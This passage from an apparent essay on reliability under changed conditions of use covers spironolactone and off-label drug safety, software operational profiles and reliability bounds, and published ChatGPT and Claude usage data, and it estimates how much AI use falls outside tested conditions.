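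Dose does not explain the difference from RALES, because about a quarter of Tayside's heart failure patients on the drug took more than the trial's maximum of 50 mg a day. Wei and colleagues credit careful monitoring. Potassium tests on spironolactone patients doubled between early 1999 and late 2001, as did the number of patients, so each patient averaged about five tests per half-year both before and after RALES. That average exceeds the trial's schedule, although patients in hospital may account for many of the tests. Mild hyperkalemia became more common while severe hyperkalemia did not, as one would expect if doctors caught rising levels early. Of 578 patients whose potassium went above 6 mmol/L between 1995 and 2001, 78% stopped taking the drug and another 6% reduced the dose.

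This makes it plausible that monitoring prevented harm, but Wei and colleagues did not compare similar patients with and without monitoring. A doctor responding online to *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* objected that the cohort included younger people than the Ontario study and that the analysis did not adjust for other risk factors. The doctor also pointed out that the British health service began paying family doctors for such blood tests in 2004. These payments could explain some of the later testing, but not the results up to 2001.

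Wei and colleagues expected other regions to have monitoring similar to Tayside's, but evidence from the rest of Britain complicates the explanation. In *Biochemical monitoring after initiation of aldosterone antagonist therapy*, Sinnott, Mansfield and colleagues (2017) studied 10,546 British patients who started spironolactone or a related drug between 2004 and 2014 while taking an ACE inhibitor or similar medicine. Only 31% had a blood test within two weeks, and patients who already had high potassium were no more likely to get one. Among patients tested within two months, 2.0% had potassium of 6 mmol/L or more, so limited monitoring did not lead to hyperkalemia in most patients. But nobody knows the potassium levels of untested patients, and in 2016 the British drug regulator warned of increasing reports of life-threatening cases. Monitoring probably helped in Tayside, but it is unclear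 how much of the contrast with Ontario it explains.

The Tayside records support the limits that the RALES investigators set. Among heart failure patients who developed hyperkalemia, 76% had previously had a creatinine level above 220 µmol/L, equivalent to the trial's exclusion limit, so the trial would have excluded most of them.

### Off-label prescribing and side effects

Spironolactone was not an isolated case. Blankart and Lichtenberg matched 1.6 million US prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 with the medical conditions patients reported. They classed 25% as off-label because the patient had no condition for which the FDA had approved the drug. If only the condition linked to the prescription counted, the figure would be about 44%. Earlier estimates they cite range from 11% in Quebec to 38% in the United States.

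Blankart and Lichtenberg also found that 54% of prescriptions went to someone with a contraindication, and that only a third were both indicated and free of contraindications. The 54% is hard to take at face value because it comes from matching drugs with broad disease categories, so it probably includes many cases in which a doctor knew of the risk and reasonably accepted it. A British estimate they mention, based on computerized medication records, puts contraindicated use at only about 4 per 1,000 patients a year among people taking several drugs.

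The best evidence on whether departures from approved use do harm comes from Quebec. An electronic record system there required doctors to give a reason for every new prescription, which is usually not required elsewhere, as The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown* explains. Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, used the system's records to follow 151,305 new prescriptions for 46,021 adults. Adverse drug events occurred 19.7 times per 10,000 person-months in off-label use and 12.5 times in approved use. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the off-label rate was 44% higher (95% interval 30% to 60%).

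The excess was concentrated in uses without strong scientific evidence, which made up 81% of the off-label prescriptions, according to The Rheumatologist. For these uses, the adjusted rate was 54% higher than in approved use. For off-label uses with strong evidence, it was 10% higher, with an interval from 12% lower to 38% higher, so any extra risk was too small for the study to detect. Patients who get drugs off-label may be sicker in ways the adjustment missed, but the pattern suggests that the evidence behind a use matters more than whether the label lists it. A label is out of date as soon as someone runs a good trial of a new use, and may stay so for years if no company applies to change it.

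### What regulators learn after approval

Even patients who closely match a drug's label may suffer harms that no trial revealed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% of them had a new safety event (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and 59 safety communications. Downing told Pharmacy Times that the risks emerged on average four years after approval.

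Some of these discoveries would occur even if trial patients and later patients were exchangeable. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 2,000. If 1,000 people take it in a trial, there is about a 61% chance that none of them will have the reaction, even if they are a random sample of later patients. If a million people then take the drug, about 500 will have the reaction. A harm that appears only after a year of treatment is different, because no patient in a six-month trial is treated for that long, however many enroll.

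The count also depends on how actively regulators look for problems and on how a study defines a safety event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early on limited evidence. It reports a later safety action for 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. But most of those actions added to the ordinary warnings on the label, and Downing and colleagues did not count such additions. Only six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning.

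Withdrawal was rare in both groups of drugs. Far more often, the FDA kept the drug on the market and changed what doctors and patients knew about its risks. The FDA can also extend a drug's approved use when new evidence arrives. In 2025 it approved finerenone, a newer relative of spironolactone, for heart failure patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or more, after a trial in that population.

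### Use that someone can recognize as outside the tests

Doctors do not always follow the limits on a drug, but researchers can measure how often they depart from them. That is a stronger basis for a contrast with AI than doctors' compliance. Researchers could report that 31% of American spironolactone prescriptions fell outside the RALES criteria because the trial's investigators had written those criteria down, mostly as numbers that hospitals also record. A doctor with a potassium result of 5.4 mmol/L could have checked one patient against the criteria in a few seconds.

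Recognizing when use departs from the tested conditions depends on records. Bozkurt, Agoston and Knowlton (2003), in *Complications of inappropriate use of spironolactone in heart failure*, reviewed 104 patients who started spironolactone after the first news of RALES. According to AAFP's *Inappropriate Use of Spironolactone in Heart Failure*, doctors had not noted symptom severity in 65% of the files, so nobody could tell from them whether those patients belonged to the tested population. Recognizing a departure also does not prevent it. Michos and colleagues report that doctors still seldom follow the guidelines on blood tests for this class of drugs, more than 25 years after RALES.

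A general-purpose model usually comes with no comparable description of its tested use, although a developer could in principle write one. Usage policies forbid some requests but permit almost everything else, whether or not an evaluator has tried anything like it. A user with an untested kind of task has no equivalent of the potassium limit to check, and a researcher who later studies the model's failures can't easily count how many came from such tasks.

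## How reliability testing models the conditions of use

Engineers who test software for reliability write an operational profile, which lists the ways people will use a system and the probability of each. They then draw test cases according to those probabilities. If the profile is right and stays right, the tested cases are exchangeable with later ones.

### Musa's operational profile

Software fails when an input triggers a fault, meaning a mistake in the program. Users run into some faults every day and others almost never. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a classic study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes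 a failure every five years.

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, used the operational profile to make testing account for how often each operation is used. Testers first identify who or what can start an operation, such as different types of user, other systems or the software itself, and then list the operations. In an example from Musa (1999), a phone service forwards calls to wherever a subscriber plans to be, so its operations include entering new numbers, forwarding a voice call and forwarding a fax. A typical list has between 20 and several hundred operations, according to lecture slides by Briand (2010). The testers estimate how many times per hour each operation occurs, using field records if they have them, and divide each rate by the total to get a probability. Where the order of operations matters, they can describe use as a chain of states with a probability for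 each step, as the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) explains.

In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) tell testers to choose cases in proportion to their probabilities in the operational profile, record how long the program runs between failures, and continue until they are as confident as they want to be that the failure rate is low enough. In their example, 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time, with engineers fixing faults along the way, gave 95% confidence that the remaining rate was below about 1.5 failures an hour. If testers sample strictly from the profile, the rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field as long as nobody changes the software. Musa and Ackerman wanted suppliers to check this, and suggested building usage meters into products because a count of field failures means little without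 knowing the amount of use.

If operation $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of all use and fails with probability $p_i$, the overall probability of failure is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i.$$

This has the same form as the transport formula for drug trials, with failure probabilities in place of treatment effects.

Suppose customers of a bank use its software either to check a balance, which fails 0.01% of the time, or to send money abroad, which fails 1% of the time. If 99% of uses are balance checks, the overall failure rate is

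$$0.99 \times 0.01\% + 0.01 \times 1\% \approx 0.02\%.$$

If transfers grow to 10% of uses, it becomes

$$0.90 \times 0.01\% + 0.10 \times 1\% \approx 0.11\%.$$

Failures are now more than five times as common, although the program is the same and neither operation has become less reliable.

A set of 3,000 tests drawn from the original profile would have given little warning. Only about 30 would be transfers, and there would be a 55% chance that none of the 3,000 failed. Testers who think the mix may change can instead run 1,500 tests of each operation and reweight the results to fit any mix of the two.

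### When use departs from the profile

Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, cite Musa's estimates that developing a profile takes between one person-week and one person-year, with an average of about two person-months for a project with ten developers. Engineers who know a physical plant can often judge how frequently each function of its software will be needed. Judgments about software that people use directly are often wrong, because people use new functions in ways nobody foresaw. A new function can also change how often people use the old ones. For word processors and spreadsheets, Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a single profile makes sense. Testers can construct an average user, but perhaps no actual user works that way.

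In theory, errors in the operational profile can make the estimated reliability wrong by any amount. Some authors expect the errors that occur in practice to have small effects, but Littlewood and Strigini thought there was too little experience for a tester to know in advance which approximations were safe.

Field records are consistent with the concern that reliability changes when the conditions of use change, but they don't establish by how much. Engineers at Bell Labs used an operational profile to test a large industrial system, then compared the reliability they expected with what they measured in a beta test before general release. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) attributes the discrepancies to differences in the operational profile. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) shows the field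 record of a commercial teleswitch whose reliability generally improved over time but dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use. Bishop suggests that the drop might have been caused by the move from field trials to full operation. Both explanations are plausible, but both were proposed after the fact, and other causes are possible, such as repairs that introduced new faults.

Bishop's experiments are better evidence because they vary only the inputs. One used a nuclear reactor shutdown program with 12 known faults. Bishop measured how often each fault caused a failure when sensor readings clustered in the middle of their range and when they were spread evenly. From these rates he calculated what would happen if engineers tested and repaired the program under one distribution and then used it under the other. Switching from middle readings in testing to evenly spread readings in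 use greatly increased the probability of failure, while the opposite switch reduced it.

Bishop also derives a factor by which to raise an upper bound on the failure rate when use changes. If $q_j$ is how often section $j$ of the program runs per test, $q'_j$ how often it runs per use, and $L_j$ its length out of a total $L$, the factor is

$$S = \sum_j \frac{L_j}{L} \cdot \frac{q'_j}{q_j}.$$

Take a program with a shared section and two branches, each ten lines long. Tests follow one branch 99% of the time and the other 1%, and later use divides evenly between them. The factor is

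$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{0.5}{0.99} + \frac{0.5}{0.01}\right) \approx 17,$$

nearly all of it due to the branch that the tests neglected. If the tests had divided evenly and later use had been 99 to 1, the factor would have been exactly 1. In the reactor program it reached 346 when tests used readings from the middle and operation used readings near the extremes, but only 1.2 when the tests had spread readings evenly.

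This suggests that testers who are unsure of future use should spread their tests widely. Bishop does not want them to give up realistic profiles, partly because loops and linked decisions make perfectly even testing of a real program almost impossible. The method also assumes that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its section of code runs. The method would be hard to apply to a language model, which does much the same arithmetic whatever a user asks.

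### The test time that very low failure rates demand

Even with a perfect profile, there is a limit to what testing can show. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight control system that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is

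$$\frac{10}{-\ln(1 - 10^{-9})} \approx 10^{10} \text{ hours},$$

or 1.14 million years. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for a single failure, and one failure would give a very imprecise estimate of the rate.

Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined whether engineers could save time by fixing faults as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A program that handles ten inputs a second would have to reach about three failures in $10^{15}$ inputs to meet the one-in-a-billion target. If the trend continued to that rate, engineers would need to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

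Testing remains useful for more modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini cite a synchronization fault that delayed the first launch of the Space Shuttle. The fault had a probability of more than 1 in 100 of occurring on each mission, so a moderate amount of realistic testing would probably have caught it. But they also show that a clean record supports little by itself, because under reasonable assumptions, software that has run for a given time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

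The lower the target failure rate, the more accurate the profile has to be. Suppose a profile leaves out an operation that makes up one use in 100,000 and fails half the time. That operation adds five failures per million uses. This hardly affects a claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but if the claim is less than once in a million, the true rate could be six times the claimed limit.

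### "Proven in use" under IEC 61508

Reusing software that has run for years elsewhere seems to avoid the cost of testing. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, includes guidelines for judging existing software by its operating record. Engineers call software that passes this assessment "proven in use".

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a client who wants to run critical software on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of the relevant function. By the rule of three, 30 million failure-free hours are enough for 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in ten million hours. For 99% confidence, 46 million are enough. The logs exceed both figures, but Ladkin and Littlewood say this approach generally won't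 work because the conditions for the calculation do not hold.

Estimating reliability in a new use from a record of past runs requires the inputs in both to have the same distribution. Someone must have noticed every failure, including any that another failure masked. The software must start each run from a defined state with nothing left over from the last, and its chance of failure must stay constant. There must also be very high assurance that no unrecorded feature of the environment affected the results.

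Their examples show how easily a record of past operation can mislead. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops performing its normal function, and a particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. Earlier users may never have entered that combination. If it occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail, even though the inputs otherwise match the old ones. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors turned on a GPS jammer. Years of logs without failures would not have revealed this dependence if the GPS signal had always been available.

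Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two input distributions be identical, "not merely similar". They treat everything an operating system receives between start-up and shutdown as one input, and such a sequence will almost never occur twice, so they cannot see how anyone would demonstrate the condition in practice. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, since new inputs need not repeat old ones if both come from the same process. But the maintenance mode justifies some of the strictness, because an engineer who knows only that two distributions are close can't tell whether the failures lie in the small part where they differ.

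Simple protection systems can come much closer to meeting the conditions. In a nuclear plant, for example, such a system may respond to a short series of readings and then reset, so one response does not affect the next.

### Reusing evidence from another operational domain

When conditions change, companies often either carry over the full operating record or discard it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a way to give the old record partial weight. They consider a driverless car whose software stays the same while its operational domain, the conditions it is meant to operate in, changes from winter to summer in one city.

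Let $X_A$ be the unknown probability that the car fails in a driving scenario in winter, and $X_B$ the same probability in summer. Before looking at the driving record, an assessor states three beliefs:

$$\Pr(X_A \le 10^{-4}) = 0.8, \quad \Pr(X_B \le 10^{-4}) = 0.8, \quad \Pr(X_B \le X_A) = 0.9.$$

The assessor is thus 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The question is how confident the assessor can be, after some driving without failures, that the summer rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

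Many probability distributions fit these three beliefs. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, updates all of them on the evidence and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that assessors therefore have to state only the beliefs they can defend. They add that the result is conservative only for a particular claim and statistical model. If failures are slightly correlated, for instance, a result that assumes independence can be considerably wrong.

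Winter driving counts toward the summer claim through the third belief. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the reported confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. The paper estimates that those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit of more winter driving levels off, which is reasonable because no amount of it can show that summer is no worse.

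The reported percentages seem slightly too high for a worst case. Without winter evidence, the calculation is short enough to check by hand. The stated beliefs allow an 80% probability that the summer failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 20% probability that it is just above 1 in 1,000. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the confidence would be

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9999^{200}}{0.8 \times 0.9999^{200} + 0.2 \times 0.999^{200}} \approx 0.827,$$

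which is lower than 84.4%. The exchange rate of 1,000 to 120 is therefore best taken as an illustration.

The basis for the 90% matters more. The paper supports it with a fall in the share of adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. But the comparison also depends on how often the car fails within each kind of scenario. Suppose it fails in 1 of 2,000 adverse scenarios all year, and in 1 of 100,000 ordinary ones in winter. If more cyclists in summer raise the rate in ordinary scenarios to 1 in 20,000, summer is worse overall, at about 9 failures per 100,000 scenarios compared with 8 in winter. The assessor would need a reason to think this unlikely before relying on the weather statistics.

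### Measuring how representative a scenario suite is

Developers test driverless cars largely on scenario suites, collections of driving situations described by features such as weather and road type. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure how closely the mix in a suite matches the mix on the road. They sort scenarios into categories and calculate the total variation distance,

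$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |s_k - u_k|,$$

where $s_k$ is category $k$'s share of the suite and $u_k$ its share of real driving. The distance is 0 if the two mixes are the same and 1 if they have no category in common. For the two mixes of bank customers above, it is 0.09.

This measure is useful for assurance because it bounds the error that a wrong mix of categories can cause. If the car's failure rate within each category is the same in testing as on the road, the two overall failure rates can differ by at most $D$.

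Nobody knows the real shares exactly, so the method starts from a prior estimate, updates it with observed counts, and repeats the calculation with different amounts of trust in the prior to give a range. In the paper's synthetic example, two options each for weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed make 32 categories. A suite of 1,600 scenarios deliberately includes extra bad weather, city streets and night driving. The distance is between 0.0011 and 0.0045, a mismatch below 0.5%, and the paper calls the suite highly representative.

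The small figure appears to result from how the example is built. The example has no separate road data and seems to use the suite's own 1,600 counts as field observations. These counts far outweigh the prior, which has the weight of only 5 to 20 observations, so the estimated road conditions are almost a copy of the suite. A suite built with the stated weights would be roughly 10% away from the road conditions that the prior assumes. The paper acknowledges a related danger in practice, that a suite and the estimate of road conditions may come from the same limited data and share its biases.

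A real mismatch of 0.5% would also leave room for an extra failure in every 200 scenarios, five times the target of 1 in 1,000 in the winter and summer example. And the distance depends on the categories used. A suite could contain the right share of bad weather and still have no fog.

### Operational profiles for language models

Researchers have begun to apply the same approach to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. In an evaluation from this paper, cited by Zhao, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were of the first kind and 10% of the second, the user could expect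 about 87% correct answers. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be about 59%. These mixes are hypothetical because the evaluation did not measure how people use the model.

Zhao thinks that the old concept of reliability still applies but that the modeling is much harder. For a safety function in a power plant, engineers can work out the demands on it from the plant. For a driverless car, they need probabilities for routes, weather, traffic and other drivers' behavior within a stated domain. A language model's profile has to cover users, purposes, languages, earlier conversation and documents, all of which change over time.

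Testers would need to know how often users choose each prompt format as well as how often they bring each task, because the same task can have very different failure rates depending on how a user presents it. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

Zhao addresses this by making claims about particular users and services. The example is a customer-support system that answers questions about bills and cannot change accounts. A company might accept the system only if it has 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice. About 120 independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough if the company drew them at random from its customers' actual conversations. The company would need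 to reassess the claim after any substantial change in the service or in what customers ask.

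## How much of general-purpose AI use is new

An engineer writing an operational profile starts by listing what the system does. A general-purpose model comes with no such list because its developer offers it for an open range of tasks, so evaluators have to work from records of use. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish enough of these records for ChatGPT and Claude that someone could write a rough profile of either chatbot over a few months. It is less clear how much of later use that profile would miss.

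### What people ask for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and took one message from each. A language model read each message, with up to ten earlier ones for context, and assigned it to one of 24 categories, such as translation or how-to advice. The researchers grouped these categories into seven topics, three of which (practical guidance, writing and seeking information) made up about 77% of use.

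The study's categories of use can cover more varied tasks than the operations in a software tester's operational profile, even though the lists are similar in length. The list of 24 categories is about as long as a short profile, and the study's finest scheme, with 333 work activities, is still within the range that testers use. For example, a program forwards a fax in much the same way each time, while "how-to advice" covers both unblocking a sink and contesting an eviction. A model may fail at these two tasks at very different rates, so the category's share of use is a poor guide to how often the model will fail.

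Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, reject the assumption that any fixed set of tasks stays representative. They imagine an engineer who builds a robot for handball and badminton, and then sees it fail at polo. They would evaluate a model $M$ by its average performance over the whole environment of tasks,

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)],$$

where $f_M(t)$ is its performance on task $t$ and $Q$ gives the probability of each task. This is Musa's weighted sum with an open list of operations. It removes the need for a permanent list, but evaluators still have to know $Q$ or draw a representative sample from it.

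Anthropic's Economic Index uses a much finer scheme. It matches conversations with the job tasks in O*NET, a catalogue of occupations that the US Department of Labor supports. The January edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), reports more than 3,000 different work tasks in a sample from November 2025. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer product, and the most common, correcting errors in software, made up 6%. Each of the other tasks therefore made up, on average, at most about one conversation in 4,000, so a random sample of 3,000 test cases would include, on average, less than one case of each.

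Use was more concentrated among businesses that reach Claude through its API, the interface for building a model into other software, where the top ten tasks made up 32% of use. Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools, work mainly on software. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes nearly half to software engineering and no more than a few percent to any other field. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that software accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Software is the largest field in both studies, although counting tool calls gives extra weight to work with many steps, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the tool.

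The mix also depends heavily on the product. Programming makes up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while an earlier Anthropic study cited by Chatterji and colleagues put it at 33% of work-related Claude conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applies OpenAI's topic categories to Australian conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had with OpenAI's models through another website. Self-expression, which includes chitchat and role play, made up 41% of non-work conversations in that sample, compared with 11% in OpenAI's global data. The same weights can serve a chatbot, a coding agent and thousands of business customers, so a profile of the model's use would have to weight each of these by its share of the total. Public data do not allow this. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers use up to September 2026, leaves out business accounts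 and its coding agent, Codex.

### How fast the mix changes

Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT use and technical help from 12% to about 5%. Seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, and multimedia from 2% to just over 7%. Practical guidance stayed near 29%, which leaves a rise of about 4 points for the remaining topics together. The total variation distance between the two years, the measure that developers of driverless cars use to compare scenario suites with real roads, is therefore about

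$$\tfrac12\,(12 + 7 + 10 + 5 + 4) = 19 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Even if a model's failure rate within each topic stayed the same, its overall rate could in principle have changed by that much, though the change would be far smaller if the topics had similar failure rates. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year, mainly because existing users changed how they used it rather than because new users joined.

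Some changes are regular enough to include in a profile. In *Learning curves*, the March edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. School holidays probably explain some of the fall in coursework. In the June edition, for which Anthropic (2026) began sampling continuously, personal use rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, about twice the increase between November and February.

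### The Good-Turing estimate

However long the list of known uses is, some later conversations will belong to kinds that it lacks. The mathematician Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate how many. If a sample contains $n$ conversations, and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next conversation is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

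The argument relies on exchangeability. The last conversation in the sample differs in kind from all the others only if its kind appears exactly once. If the conversations are exchangeable, each is equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is $N_1/n$. The chance that the next conversation to arrive is of a new kind is almost the same.

For example, if 10,000 conversations include 1,200 kinds that appear once, the estimate is 1,200/10,000, or 12%. If evaluators had tested a model only on the kinds in the sample, about 12% of later conversations would fall outside their tests. A few more tests would not close this gap, because it must consist of many rare kinds. A single kind with anything like a 12% share would almost certainly have appeared in the sample. After 3,000 tests without a failure, nearly all of the worst-case failure rate would come from a gap of this size.

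The estimate applies only to conversations that are exchangeable with the sample. In Anthropic's data, tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, so a sample from one week in May would be a poor guide to April. A new product causes a more serious problem. Multimedia use jumped when OpenAI gave ChatGPT new image-generation capabilities in spring 2025, and counting the rare kinds of conversation in earlier data could not have predicted the increase.

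Automated use makes it harder to choose what to count. A business may send a model thousands of requests of a kind that no other customer sends. A count of the kinds requested only once leaves this kind out, although it suggests that the next customer may also bring something new. Evaluators can deal with this by sampling customers instead of requests. If 300 kinds of task each come from only one customer in a sample of 1,000, the same reasoning predicts that the next customer will bring 0.3 new kinds on average.

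Outsiders can't make these calculations from published tables that leave out rare kinds of use. To protect privacy, Anthropic's agent study excludes every cluster with too few tool calls or customers. Outsiders could make the estimate if a company published the number of kinds that appear once, which it could do without describing any of them.

### What counts as a new kind

The answer also depends on how finely conversations are divided into kinds. OpenAI's 24 categories would probably all appear many times in 10,000 conversations, which gives an estimate of 0%. If every different wording counts as a separate kind, nearly all the kinds in those same conversations appear only once, and the estimate is close to 100%.

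For assurance, two conversations belong to the same kind if nobody has reason to expect a failure more in one than in the other. This is conditional exchangeability, and a classification scheme built to study the economy may not provide it. In the March data, people who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about 3 percentage points higher than newer users, even when Anthropic compared them within the same narrow task. Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded. Sharing a task therefore did not make the conversations exchangeable in success. But a scheme that treats every difference in wording as a new kind will count conversations as new even where the model behaves no differently.

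The schemes can also misclassify. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan with the same title as OpenAI's, compares automatic labels with human ones. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for whether a conversation concerned work, coursework or personal matters, but only 0.55 for what the user intended. Humans gave the same label to only 35% of the messages that the classifier labeled as expressing something, rather than asking or requesting. Such errors can make a common request look rare, or hide an unusual one in a large category.

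Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, avoid a fixed list of categories. They studied WildChat users' opening requests from April 2023 to May 2024, separating what each user wanted from how the user phrased it. They then converted the text into vectors, so that similar texts lay close together, and counted a request as a new type if it was far enough from all the user's earlier types. For 2,032 long-term users, the average number of request types after $i$ sessions was about

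$$0.645\,i + 0.898.$$

About two in three sessions brought a new type, and the rate did not slow down. The number of types still grew linearly when the researchers changed the distance used to separate one type from another, although a smaller distance produces more types. In contrast, users settled on two to four ways of phrasing requests within about five sessions.

These types were new to the user, but not necessarily to the model or its evaluators. When someone first asks for a cover letter, the model may already have received many such requests. Anthropic's March edition supports this distinction by reporting that use of Claude.ai had become more varied, with the top ten tasks falling from 24% to 19% of conversations in three months, but that almost all the tasks had appeared in earlier samples.

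Part of this result follows from the method, because a fixed catalogue of job tasks can't reveal an activity that isn't in it. The result is still informative, because many listed tasks could have appeared for the first time. About half of all occupations had less than a quarter of their tasks represented in Claude's records. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people double the number of distinct tasks they have tried within six months of signing up, but that count covers only 53 categories, which leaves less room for new tasks to appear.

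### Unprecedented or repetitive

One view is that new abilities and products create uses that no earlier record could have prepared evaluators for. Anthropic writes in its June edition that most use of Claude was conversation a year earlier, but long agent tasks had since become so common that the company had to change its methods. In Stein's data, tools that let agents change files or other systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool use in 16 months. Automated sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled their shares of Claude's API use in the three months to February 2026. Rare uses in Anthropic's agent study included moving containers of metallic sodium in laboratories, although the company can't tell which of these actions were simulations.

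Gains in capability can make use differ from test conditions even though each new model gets new tests, because companies run many of those tests before release, when the only records of use come from earlier models. Use also changes when a model's weights stay the same. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that capability alone explains it. Chatterji and colleagues similarly attribute part of the growth in messages per user to people slowly discovering new uses for abilities that ChatGPT already had.

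The opposing position is that most use is repetitive, and that a new task does not have to produce new behavior from the model. Over the same months, the median stretch of work in Claude Code stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growing use for "increasingly recurring tasks", although more specialized work tasks were also gaining share. The main uses stayed in place even after a new image product launched in April 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia then reached 7.8% of messages, which was not far above its share in mid-2025 and still behind guidance, writing and information-seeking.

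The evidence that most use is repetition is strong. It supports claims about rare failures much less strongly, because unfamiliar kinds of use that make up only 1% of the total could still push the overall failure rate above a bound of 0.1%. How likely this is depends on how well the model's behavior carries over between tasks, which cannot be learned from usage counts.

Companies hold data that could distinguish between the two positions. They could fix a classification that allows for new kinds, apply it to a random sample of conversations with one model, and record the Good-Turing estimate. Six months later they could sample the same model's conversations again and measure the share whose kinds were absent from the first sample. If the estimate was 12% and the later figure is 13%, the first sample was a good guide to how much would be new. A figure of 30% would mean that uses had changed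 in ways that could not be estimated from the first sample. Samples from just before and after a product launch, with the model's weights unchanged, would show how much of the change came from the product.

The companies would also need to compare failures in new and familiar kinds of use, by the same standard. If 12% of 10,000 later conversations were of new kinds, finding no failures in those 1,200 would put an upper bound of about 0.25% on their failure rate, provided the conversations were roughly independent. That result would support the view that novelty matters little, even if new uses kept arriving. OpenAI already publishes monthly shares of messages for each work activity, but these figures don't include the model's failure rate at each one.

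## How users and tools change the system that was tested

Even a familiar kind of request can have a different outcome in use than in testing, because the outcome depends on more than the model. Evaluators usually send a model a fixed prompt and score the reply. In use, a person decides what to tell the model and what to do with its answer, other software adds instructions and tools, and the websites or files the model uses may change from one day to the next. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) illustrates how one weakness, making things up, can have different effects in different products. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments may issue the wrong refund.

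### Members of the public using medical chatbots

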